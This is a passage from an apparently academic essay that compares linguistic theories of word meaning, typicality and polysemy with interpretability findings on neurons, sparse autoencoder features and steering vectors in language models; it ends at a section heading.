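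Their example was a man who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. Onlookers may well decide that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, although hardly anyone would list jumping into pools as an attribute of drunk people. Likewise, children, pets and photograph albums have little in common until someone describes them as things to save from a burning house.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python code, and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence giving directions. It also fired on division by zero, on writing to an invalid memory address and on code asserting that 1 equals 2. The inputs that activated the feature all had something wrong with the program, even though the misspelled variable looks much more like the typo in the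 directions than like division by zero.

Templeton and colleagues supported this interpretation by changing the feature's activation. When they raised it on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. They suspected that other features represent other kinds of error, so this one probably doesn't cover them all.

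Anyone who counts concepts by function can use this to answer the evidence on family resemblance. A unit's inputs may share no attribute that a reader would notice and still have one explanation, and the network may use the unit accordingly. But explanations are easy to invent too. Rosch and Mervis remark that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent attributes that define a category. An explanation of a unit is therefore worth much more if it predicts the result of an experiment that hasn't been run, as "something is wrong with this program" could have predicted the error message.

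### Typicality in language models

Several studies have tested whether language models reflect human judgments of typicality. *Do Language Models Learn Typicality Judgments from Text?* (Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Rayz, 2021) tested whether models gave a higher probability to a statement placing an item in its category when the item was typical, and whether they more readily extended a new fact about a typical item to the whole category. On both tests, the models matched people only modestly.

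*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Chen Shani and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from the classic experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. When the models' word vectors were grouped by similarity, the groups broadly matched human categories. The models were much worse at matching typicality within a category. An item's similarity to the category's name was only weakly related to how good an example people thought the item was.

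The second result may partly reflect the choice of measure. A word's vector also encodes properties such as grammar and formality, so the distance from *robin* to *bird* depends on more than how typical a bird a robin is. Neither study looked at individual units. A closer test would record how strongly a feature for furniture fires on *chair*, *lamp* and *telephone* in similar sentences and compare the activations with Rosch's ratings. Odd numbers can vary in familiarity but not in membership, so including a feature for them would show how much of any match comes from familiarity.

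### What a weak activation means

The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are essentially all on references to the bridge, but the feature also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that the feature cleanly identified. The strong activations scored highly, and scores fell as the activations weakened.

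The weak activations might reflect low confidence that the text is about the bridge. Or the bridge might be the central case of the concept, and Alcatraz, the island prison in the same bay, a marginal one. The label might also be wrong, and the feature might stand for something like famous sights around San Francisco Bay. Templeton and colleagues also mention that the SAE may have separated its features imperfectly, or that other features with similar directions may interfere. In either of these two cases, the weak activations would be noise.

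Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Text that is plainly about Alcatraz | Effect of removing the weak activations |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The feature is inactive, because nothing suggests the bridge | On unclear text, the model becomes less likely to mention the bridge |
| Fringe | The feature is weakly active, however clear the text is | The model predicts text about Alcatraz slightly less well |
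| Wrong label | The feature is as active as a better label predicts | The effects fit the better label |
| Noise | The feature is active on some such texts, with no pattern in meaning | Almost nothing changes |

The test for low confidence is probably the easiest. San Francisco has two famous bridges, so a researcher could write a story that mentions "the bridge" and names it only a few sentences later. If activation represents confidence, it should be weak on the first mention, rise if the bridge turns out to be the Golden Gate, and disappear if it turns out to be the Bay Bridge. To test for a wrong label, a researcher could write passages about sights around the bay that never mention the Golden Gate Bridge and look for strong activations.

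The strong activations in the existing results are consistently about the bridge, which counts against a much broader label. The feature was also, on average, the most active feature for the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but that experiment only shows what a very strong activation does.

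They don't expect very weak activations to mean much. Setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse, as one would expect if those activations were noise. But the same would happen if they marked real but marginal cases that contributed little to the reconstruction, so it would be more informative to remove them and check how the model's predictions change.

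The Golden Gate Bridge is a single object rather than a category, so Alcatraz isn't a poor example of it in the way that a rug may be a poor example of furniture. If the feature has a fringe, its concept must be something wider, with the bridge at its centre, and "Golden Gate Bridge" is at best a convenient label. Alternatively, Alcatraz may be associated with the bridge without belonging to the same concept, like the associated items in Hampton's analysis that seemed typical for reasons unrelated to membership.

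Graded membership by itself is only a small problem for the goal of one concept per unit. A unit's activation is a number, so it could be high for chairs, lower for lamps and close to zero for bookends, and the unit would still represent only furniture. Zhang and Wang's mapping between concepts and units doesn't require concepts to have sharp boundaries. Graded membership is a bigger problem for any test that treats a concept as either present or absent, because someone has to choose a cut-off.

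### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Chains are harder to accommodate, because their ends may have nothing in common. Cammarata attributes most of what looks like polysemanticity in neurons to "recursive generalization", a process that produces something like these chains. During training, a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

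Superposition would lead to a different kind of mixture. If a network combines unrelated things because they seldom occur together, which things share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and a researcher can learn almost nothing from the grouping. The mixture can be explained by the neuron's history if the neuron gradually came to respond to things similar to those it already responded to.

*Zoom In* introduced superposition with a car signal that spread across neurons for dogs, in a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. Cammarata now retracts that interpretation, saying that no later neuron uses that combination, so there was no hidden car detector there. Cammarata also retrained the network, GoogLeNet, at the same size and on the same data but with later architectural improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100%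 in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. In larger versions, such a neuron split into several for particular kinds of car, much as SAE features split in larger dictionaries.

The "iy" neuron does resemble *over* in that each step is close to the one before, but the first and last are far apart. The evidence for the neuron is better in one respect, because researchers can save copies of a network during training and see what the neuron responded to at each stage. Linguists have to reconstruct the chain for *over* from finished uses and can't be sure that speakers ever followed it.

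The comparison fails in other ways. Each link in the chain for *over* connects two meanings, but the step from "iy" to "diy" depends on spelling, and only the step from "diy" to "do it yourself" preserves a meaning. A word also contributes something different to a sentence at each point in its chain, whereas a neuron always writes along the same direction. If later layers respond to that output in the same way whatever caused it, the neuron has one function. If their responses differ, it has several, and its history only explains how it acquired them. Clustering the neuron's firings into modes, as Tigges and colleagues do, could help show which is the case.

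Chains are also easy to invent. Cats' eyes shine in the dark, and British drivers follow reflective studs called cat's eyes, so a chain leads from cats to cars in two steps. Almost any two concepts could be "related" in this sense. The claim about growth is stronger because it can be tested. A neuron that responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy" would be evidence against it. Copies of the network saved during training are therefore better evidence than a plausible story about the finished network.

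Cammarata gives rough figures for how common such neurons are, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. These count each neuron's two poles separately:

| What the pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

For comparison, a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure. That project used a different model and different tools, so the improvement isn't all due to a better theory.

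Cammarata warns that the shares depend on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Each of these neurons has one subject if only strong activations count. Cammarata says that including weak ones mostly adds related subjects, rather than making a neuron unintelligible.

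Whether a neuron's activations look related also depends on the tools used to examine them. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be *boat*. The software had missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

The figures also depend on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. Cammarata doesn't think this matters much, and considers it far more important to know why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for someone trying to understand how networks learn, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use the *Titanic* neuron to detect mentions of the ship, because the neuron can still fire on a steam engine even if we understand why it learned to. That person has to choose a threshold, and the right choice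 depends on whether it would be worse to miss mentions of the *Titanic* or to flag other old steamships.

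## Meanings made in context

A speaker can give a word a new use in a single sentence, whereas a neuron acquires new uses gradually during training. Someone who sees a friend swinging along the monkey bars might say "John is a gibbon". Anyone nearby would understand that John is agile, even though dictionaries don't list "agile person" under *gibbon*. Liu, who gives this example, writes the new meaning as GIBBON*, where the asterisk marks an ad hoc concept, a meaning built for one occasion.

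A waiter who says "the ham sandwich wants his bill" also extends a phrase, from a dish to the customer who ordered it. Restaurant staff may say such things every day, but few people would call a stranger on a train "the ham sandwich" because he was eating one. Unlike *book*, the phrase can't easily be used in both senses at once. Falkum and Vicente note that it is odd to say that the ham sandwich is impatient and delicious.

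If speakers can make up meanings whenever they need them, no list of a word's senses will ever be complete. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to write down every concept in advance. If the meanings of a network's units also changed with context, that would be a much bigger problem for the goal of one concept per unit.

### How hearers work out a new meaning

The best-known account of ad hoc concepts comes from relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed to explain how people understand one another. Wilson (2003), in *Relevance and lexical pragmatics*, applies it to several ways of adjusting a word's meaning that linguists had usually explained separately:

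| Adjustment | Example | What the speaker conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | All doctors drink | They drink alcohol |
| Approximation | This coat cost 1,000 dollars | It cost about that much |
| Category extension | Federer is the new Sampras | He is a dominant player of a certain type |
| Metaphor | That book puts me to sleep | It is very boring |

Wilson argues that a single process produces them all. Suppose Peter suggests visiting his aunt in hospital and Mary replies, "I have a temperature." Taken literally, this is true of everyone and tells Peter nothing. But he expects a response to his suggestion, and he is already thinking about hospitals and illness. The interpretation that comes most easily is that Mary's temperature is too high for her to visit a patient. This responds to his suggestion, so he looks no further.

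In relevance theory, an utterance is more relevant if it leads to more worthwhile conclusions and takes less effort to process. Hearers consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and accept the first that is relevant enough. They don't have to reject the literal meaning before accepting another. When Mary says that a book puts her to sleep, Peter may never wonder whether she actually dozed off.

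The boundaries between the kinds of adjustment are also blurred. "The water is boiling" could be an approximation if the water is at 98 degrees, or an exaggeration if it is just too hot for a bath, with no obvious point where one becomes the other. Context does more than set a standard of precision. If a lecture runs "from five to six", a student with a busy day may not mind a late start and an early finish, but will mind an early start and a late finish.

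Wilson also draws on work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that complicates Rosch's findings on typicality. People can say which examples are typical of a category they have never considered before, such as things that can fall on your head. They can't be consulting a stored prototype, so they must work out the answer from what they know. If they do the same for birds or furniture, some of the gradation in those categories may also be produced on the spot.

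Falkum's argument about *rabbit* also applies to accounts that build the possible readings into a word's dictionary entry. A *good book* is usually good to read, and an entry for *book* could include that purpose. But the purpose can also come from the context, as when a good book is a heavy one for propping open a door or a dull one for helping an insomniac sleep.

Relevance theory has more difficulty explaining how a waiter can use "the ham sandwich" to mean a customer. GIBBON* broadens the usual concept to cover agile people as well as gibbons, whereas the waiter's phrase refers to the customer and not the sandwich. Carston (2010), in *Lexical pragmatics, ad hoc concepts and metaphor*, accepts that such uses neither narrow nor broaden the original concept. Relevance might explain why the customer is the obvious interpretation, but the theory still needs a separate account of how a word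 for one thing can refer to another.

### From a single use to a stored sense

Wilson describes how a one-off adjustment to a word's meaning may become frequent enough for a community to adopt it as an extra sense. *Hoover*, for example, began as a brand name, and many British speakers now use it for any vacuum cleaner. In *Ad Hoc Concepts, Polysemy and the Lexicon*, Carston (2019) takes ad hoc concepts to be the source of much of the polysemy that speakers store.

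The change can also happen at different times for different people. Carston imagines hearing that a colleague has taken ideas from several theories and "stewed them together". A hearer who has never met this use of *stew* can use what they know about stewed tea and people getting into a stew to work out that the result is a mess. Someone who already has a concept for that kind of muddled work only has to retrieve it. Carston therefore allows for a range, from established concepts that lack a word to temporary ones that may never be used again.

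People need little practice to understand a new use of a word. In experiments by Eve Clark, Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, people found newly coined verbs, as in "the newspaper boy porched the newspaper", no harder to understand than regular verbs. Understanding a use easily is therefore poor evidence that a person has stored it as a sense of the word.

Some philosophers object to giving inference such a large role. Devitt (2021), in *Semantic Polysemy and Psycholinguistics*, argues that polysemy is typically semantic, meaning that the senses belong to the language, so hearers don't have to infer them from the speaker's purposes. Most of this is compatible with Carston's account of how senses arise. The vacuum-cleaner sense of *hoover* could have begun as an inference and since become a convention. A conventional sense can still be stretched, as Wilson points out, so storing more senses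 doesn't remove the need for inference.

A word's senses are hard to count because conventions form gradually. A use can be new to one speaker and routine to another, so two lists of the word's senses could differ and both be accurate if they describe different people.

### Does a word have a meaning of its own?

Contextualists hold that what any word contributes to a sentence depends partly on context, even when the word's meaning seems stable. In an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, a woman called Pia has painted some reddish maple leaves green. When a photographer wants something green for a picture, Pia can truthfully say, "The leaves are green." When a botanist asks for green leaves, the same sentence about the same leaves seems false. Neither *leaves* nor *green* has an obvious second dictionary sense that would explain the difference.

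Philosophers generally agree that some words need context. The fixed rule for *I* is that it refers to the speaker, and context determines who that is. Philosophers call this saturation. *Green* doesn't need context to complete its meaning in this way. If context changes what *green* contributes, the word's meaning doesn't require the change, and they call this modulation.

More radical contextualists say that a word's stored meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says. The most extreme, meaning eliminativists, deny that words have stored meanings at all. The psychologist Douglas Hintzman suggested that hearers could rely on memories of how people have used the word before. The philosopher Agustín Rayo says each word has a "grab-bag" of memories, images and facts that people draw on as needed.

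Opponents reply that hearers must start from some stored meaning. Someone who had never heard of gibbons would learn very little from "John is a gibbon". Even relevance theorists, who treat a word's stored meaning as only a clue, still need words to have one. Semantic minimalists such as Emma Borg go further and say that sentences have literal meanings that stay the same from one use to the next, even if speakers usually convey something else. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argue that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true.

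The reply is convincing about storage, but it doesn't show that people store a single meaning. An eliminativist can agree that hearers remember a lot about gibbons and about the word *gibbon*. The remaining dispute is whether part of what they remember is the word's meaning and the rest is general knowledge. Linguists who propose underspecified core meanings face the same question about where the core ends.

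### A fixed starting point that never survives

A transformer shows one way a word's meaning could have a fixed starting point and still change constantly with context. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2024) asks what theory of meaning the architecture would amount to, assuming these models interpret the text they process.

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a fixed vector, called a token embedding. *Rock* starts with the same vector in a sentence about cliffs as in one about guitars. Self-attention then brings in information from other words. For each word *i*, the model computes three vectors, a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. Leaving out a scaling constant, one attention head computes:

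$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}\qquad\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The weight *a*ᵢⱼ is large when the query of word *i* matches the key of word *j*, so the output for *rock* might depend heavily on *guitar*. Training determines what counts as a match. Models have many such heads in each of many layers, which gives each word a vector specific to its context.

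Grindrod classes this as a form of contextualism. The process changes practically every word, and nothing in the token embedding has to trigger it, so it is modulation rather than saturation. It isn't eliminativism, because each word has a stored vector, or radical contextualism, because the token embedding and the final vector are the same kind of object, with the same number of dimensions. In a version of BERT, the nearest neighbours of the token embedding for *horse* include *horses*, *dog*, *cattle* and *bike*, which suggests that the embedding already carries a good deal of meaning.

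The neighbours are better evidence than the matching dimensions, since a list of random numbers could also have the right length. Even so, the embedding is an odd sort of literal meaning. The nearest neighbours of *rock* include *stone*, *boulder* and *cliff*, but also *pop* and *punk*, so the vector lies somewhere between geology and music, a meaning no speaker ever intends. Grindrod acknowledges that the architecture treats homonyms like polysemous words, as if *rock* had one core meaning to adjust, although the vector might also record that the word is ambiguous.

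Grindrod concludes that transformers combine two views of polysemy that usually compete, one in which each word has a single core representation and another in which its uses spread over a continuous region of space. *Shades of meaning* (Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar shift in psychology, where many researchers now see dictionary senses as an artificial structure that editors impose on continuous variation.

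The model also has no obvious counterpart to the minimalists' fixed sentence meaning. The vectors for "Birds fly" change when an unrelated sentence, such as "London is the capital of France", comes before it.

This is a good account of how a transformer treats words, but it includes little about individual neurons or features. Grindrod concentrates on attention and sets aside the feed-forward (MLP) layers, whose neurons the recent interpretability studies examine. Showing that the vector for *rock* always changes doesn't show that any neuron or feature changes its meaning.

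### Words that shift and units that shift

These two claims are distinct, because a word's vector can change while the units keep their meanings, just as a model can represent *bank* with one unit for riversides and another for lenders. In a passage about a zoo, features for apes and cages might be active on *gibbon*. In the sentence about John, features for people and agility might be active instead, and the agility feature could have the same meaning as in a sentence about a gymnast or a cat.

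A unit's own meaning shifts if the unit is equally active in two contexts but contributes different information in each. If one direction meant agility in sentences about people and old age in sentences about animals, no single label would be right. A researcher checking a list of features would need to know the context to interpret each entry.

A unit can have different effects in different contexts without changing its meaning. For example, a unit that represents "the subject is plural" should lead to *are* in English and *sont* in French, because other units supply the language. To show that a unit's meaning has shifted, a researcher has to rule out that the same meaning is combining with different contexts.

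Evidence from neurons mostly favours constant meanings, since Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. But the meaning could still vary between sentences, and the J-lens is an average, so it could miss a change that occurs in only a few contexts.

### One steering vector, four tasks

The strongest challenge comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change how it behaves. If directions represent concepts, adding more of a direction should produce more of its concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector for which this fails. It steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write responses that another model judges to be negative in tone.

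In a second experiment, Hewitt made two vectors that each steer for their own task. Added together, they steer for a third task unrelated to either:

$$\alpha_i v \rightarrow \text{task } i \quad (i=1,\dots,4)\qquad\qquad v_1\rightarrow t_1,\quad v_2\rightarrow t_2,\quad v_1+v_2\rightarrow t_3$$

These results contradict two assumptions that Hewitt takes from Olah's description of linear representations. One is that a larger activation means a more intense feature or greater confidence that it is present. The other is that adding two features represents both together.

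In the first result, the length of *v* determines the task, so later parts of the model must respond to the vector in a strongly non-linear way. Superposition doesn't explain this, because if *v* were just the sum of four directions, one for each task, making it longer would strengthen all four at once.

The second experiment bears more directly on context. The first varies the vector's strength, so someone could say that each strength has its own constant meaning, much as Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the second, *v*₁ keeps the same strength but its effect changes when *v*₂ is present, as one would expect of a unit whose meaning shifts with context.

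But Hewitt created the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each one until it had the desired effects, rather than finding them in a model. The vectors reveal something about how the model responds to them, but the model may never produce them when it processes ordinary text.

Hewitt anticipates and rejects this objection. Vectors from gradient descent steer better than the usual alternatives, such as the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. Hewitt sees no reason to call an average or an SAE feature more natural than these vectors. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

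For the question of what a model's units mean, a unit can reasonably be defined as a direction that the model itself activates, at the strength in question, on ordinary text. A researcher could look for passages where the activations contain as much of Hewitt's vector as each steering strength adds. If these amounts occur naturally and the passages relate to the four tasks, the vector is a real example of a unit whose meaning changes. If they never occur, the experiment shows only what steering can make the model do.

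There is some reason to expect the second outcome, at least at high strengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle* reports the criticism that adding a steering vector can push activations outside their normal range. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* emphasises that adding a vector changes both the direction and length of the total activation. Steering at four strengths therefore puts the model in four different states, some of which may be unlike anything in its training.

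Another possible test of whether a direction is natural to the model is whether many examples share it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) finds that steering works better when the activation differences between positive and negative examples point in similar directions. Steering is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the target behaviour. By this test, a direction shared by many examples is more likely to be natural to the model than one found only by an optimiser.

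However, networks can learn representations of this kind without anyone designing them. Hewitt cites work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks, an older architecture, to repeat sequences. The networks learned "onion-like" representations in which scale helped to indicate an item's position. So strength can carry different information even without steering, though this is weak evidence about how large transformers represent ordinary concepts.

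Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. For instance, the experiments don't show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature changes its meaning, but they give another reason not to infer its ordinary role from its effects at ten times its normal maximum.

For safety, the origin of the vector matters less. A researcher who steers a model to be more honest needs to know that slightly increasing the steering strength, or adding a second vector, won't produce unrelated behaviour. Hewitt's advice to test interventions thoroughly, rather than trust that directions combine additively, applies whether or not the model uses such vectors itself.

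### Can fixed units produce new meanings?

Defenders of constant units still have to explain where GIBBON* comes from. The simplest explanation is that the model combines units it already has for gibbons, people and agility. Many combinations are possible, and the same units can express many shades of meaning because their activations vary in strength.

Linguists disagree about a similar proposal for people. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez Manrique suggest that in "my girlfriend is an angel", the ad hoc concept is made of simpler ones such as KIND and GOOD. Carston doubts this, and holds that *angel* expresses a concept without parts, which gives access to what the hearer knows about angels. The hearer uses this knowledge to reach a new concept, also without parts, which descriptions such as "kind and good" only roughly paraphrase.

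A network with constant units could work either way. It could activate the parts of GIBBON* directly, or activate a gibbon unit that leads later layers to retrieve the fact that gibbons are agile. In the second case, the gibbon unit always does the same job, and the context determines which fact the model retrieves.

Adding units together wouldn't be enough, though, because the model must also weaken or suppress some of its associations with gibbons, such as fur, when it represents John. Other metaphors convey a property that the literal object doesn't have. "Robert is a bulldozer" suggests that Robert is insensitive, but insensitivity isn't a property of bulldozers. A network would need some later unit that responds to the combination of a person and a bulldozer. Each unit could still have a constant meaning, but the rules for activating it would be more complicated than addition.

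In the ham sandwich example, the model may not represent the new meaning at the word *sandwich*. As with *book* in copredication, a model that processes text from left to right may reach *sandwich* before any context suggests the second meaning. It could then activate a unit for customers at *wants* or later, while the sandwich unit keeps its ordinary meaning throughout.

This flexibility makes the idea of constant units hard to refute, because almost any change of meaning could be attributed to another unit. The idea becomes testable if researchers name the units in advance. They could find the features that distinguish "John is a gibbon" from a sentence about a zoo, then activate them on *gibbon* in a new sentence that leaves its meaning open. If the model treats the word as describing an agile person, combination is a good explanation. If the same features at the same strengths have unrelated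 effects in different sentences, and no other active unit accounts for the difference, the units' meanings have probably changed.

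## What sparse autoencoders do with words that have several senses

Most experiments on how SAEs handle word meaning use established senses rather than new ones like GIBBON*. This is the easier case, because annotators or dictionary editors have already decided which uses of a word belong together. If each feature stands for one concept, different senses of a word should activate different features.

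### Does a different sense activate a different feature?

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built a test called PS-Eval from an existing collection of sentence pairs. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, with a label for whether its meaning is the same in each. The researchers kept 1,112 pairs, half with each label, in which GPT-2 Small treats the word as a single token. For each sentence, they found the SAE feature that was most active on the word, then compared the two:

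| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different top features | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Neither measure is much use alone. For example, an SAE with random top features would have nearly perfect specificity but almost no recall, because a pair would almost never share a top feature.

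The researchers tried PS-Eval on publicly available SAEs for three models:

| Model | Same-meaning pairs with the same top feature | Different-meaning pairs with the same top feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

If a word has the same top feature in two sentences, that is some evidence for GPT-2 that the word means the same thing in both, but almost no evidence for the other two models.

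That doesn't show that those SAEs miss the difference, because PS-Eval uses only the strongest feature. The researchers also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small, and one with their usual settings had 531 active features on average. If an SAE had a strong feature for chickens and a weaker one for food, the chicken feature could be the strongest in sentences about both farmyards and kitchens. This would count as a failure on PS-Eval, although the food feature distinguishes the two senses. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole pattern of activations in future.

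One experiment compared whole patterns, and two senses of a word were further apart in SAE features than in the model's own activations. But the experiment included only pairs with different meanings. Sparse vectors often have little in common anyway, so same-meaning pairs would have been a useful control.

To see what some of the top features represented, the researchers calculated which tokens each feature's direction promoted. For *space* in a sentence about astronauts, these included *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*. For the space between someone's teeth, they included *layout*, *occupied* and *vacated*. For *ball* in the sense of a formal dance, the top tokens included *oons*, *istics* and *park*, which look like the endings of *balloons*, *ballistics* and *ballpark*. That feature seems to be more about the letters in *ball* than about dancing.

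The labels also depend on how finely meanings are divided. "Space" counts as having the same meaning in "They stopped at an open space in the jungle" and "The space between his teeth", but a different one when it refers to the astronauts' outer space. Another annotator could reasonably have separated the first two, since people can stand in a jungle clearing but not in a gap between teeth. An SAE with one feature for open places and another for narrow gaps would score lower for making that distinction. PS-Eval therefore measures agreement with one way of dividing meanings, which is useful as long as it isn't treated as the only way.

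### Bigger dictionaries and different activation functions

Larger dictionaries helped up to a point. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy rose from 60% with 6,144 features to 67% with 49,152, then slipped to 66% with 98,304. Guessing would give 50%. At layer 6, the largest dictionary was still the most accurate, also at 67%.

Minegishi and colleagues also compared SAEs that use ReLU or TopK with a third kind, JumpReLU, which removes activations below a threshold. Newer SAEs often use TopK or JumpReLU because they give a better balance between accuracy and sparsity. The researchers ranked the three by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of pairs with the same top feature that really have the same meaning:

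$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

At layer 4, ReLU scored 0.76, the JumpReLU versions about 0.66 and the TopK versions between 0.62 and 0.66. The researchers conclude that a better balance of accuracy and sparsity doesn't necessarily produce features that match meanings better.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the ranking below first place means little. An SAE that gave both members of every pair the same top feature would have a recall of 1 and a precision of ½, for an F1 of 0.67. One JumpReLU version had almost the same figures, so it was hardly distinguishing senses. A TopK version with 384 active features had a slightly lower F1 of 0.655, but its precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.62 imply that only about 27% of its different-meaning pairs shared a top feature. It therefore separated senses much better than the JumpReLU version,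 though its precision fell to 0.52 at layer 6, so this advantage may not be reliable.

### The word or its meaning?

The *ball* feature suggests one reason why different senses so often share a top feature. The feature may represent the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this possibility in neurons by comparing pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
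|---|---|---|
| Same word | *bank* for a lender, twice | *bank* for a lender and for a riverside |
| Different words | synonyms, such as *sofa* and *couch* | unrelated words |

The study used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word, and measured how similar the MLP neurons' activations were on pairs of words. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when the same word was used with two meanings than when two different words shared a meaning.

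Their lexical contribution ratio expresses this difference as a fraction of the full range between the most and least similar conditions. Writing *M* for the average similarity in each condition:

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

It is easy to misread this as the share of the similarity that comes from the word. Suppose that sharing a word adds *w* to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds *m*, whatever else the pair has in common. The formula then becomes:

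$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{w-m}{w+m}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the word and the meaning matter equally, and the word's share of the total is (1 + *R*)/2.

In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, and the ratio was 0.45. Dividing the difference between the averages, 0.041, by that ratio gives a full range of about 0.09. If the contributions of word and meaning simply add up, sharing a word adds about 0.066 and sharing a meaning about 0.025, so the word accounts for nearly three-quarters of the effect. The total effect is small, because cosine similarity can go up to 1. Ait Hou and Hwa support the additive assumption by reporting an interaction of less than 0.04 in their models, but 0.04 would be large on a range of only 0.09.

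Two aspects of the design probably make the word look more important than it is. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the measured similarity due to meaning may be too low. Also, seven of the nine models process text from left to right. When the clue comes after the word, as in "the bank was muddy", such a model has no information yet about which sense applies, so the two senses are bound to look alike. But BERT uses the text on both sides of a word, and its ratio never fell below 0.21, so the order of the clues can explain only part of the result.

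### Where senses separate

Words matter most in the early layers. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa found that the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. The ratio didn't fall steadily in every model. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, it dropped to 0.25 halfway through and then rose to 0.54. In LLaMA-2-13B, it fell from 0.91 to 0.26 by layer 10, rose to 0.48 by layer 20 and then fell again.

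The starting point is expected, since a token has the same embedding whatever it means. The ratio for the embeddings was between 0.71 and 0.89. In left-to-right models the first MLP layer raised the ratio, though often only slightly (from 0.71 to 0.74 in GPT-2, for example). The models therefore seem to start by representing the word and gradually add information about its meaning, without completely discarding the word.

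*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measures the distance between a word's two senses in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. It uses homonyms such as *bank* and words such as *mouse* and *cloud*, whose technological senses grew out of older ones. In all three models, the senses were furthest apart in the middle layers. In Qwen, the typical cosine distance for homonyms rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42. But the model's next-word predictions kept diverging up to the final layers.

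Two senses of a word can therefore have similar activations in a late layer and still lead to different predictions. When the researchers took a word's late-layer activations from one sentence and put them into the other, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the first sentence. This is partly inevitable, because few layers remain to change the prediction, but it confirms that cosine similarity can miss a distinction that affects what the model predicts next.

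The homonyms and the words with related senses followed almost the same pattern, which might mean that models treat both kinds of ambiguity alike. But in some of the examples, as in ordinary sentences, the context that clarifies a word comes after it. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a left-to-right model processes *bank* before *river*. Scott and colleagues measured words in sentences like "the cat chased the mouse" with the nouns swapped, and ruled out changes in word position as the main cause, but differences between the preceding words could still contribute.

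Minegishi and colleagues found that the specificity of their GPT-2 SAEs improved from about the sixth layer onwards. Within layer 4, an SAE for the attention output had much higher specificity than SAEs for the MLP output or the residual stream. That fits attention's role in a transformer, which is to bring in information from the surrounding words. However, the attention SAE also had a lower F1, and the deeper SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Inconsistent features also raise specificity, as the random SAE shows, so we can't tell from specificity alone where the model separates senses.

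### Features that ignore the sense

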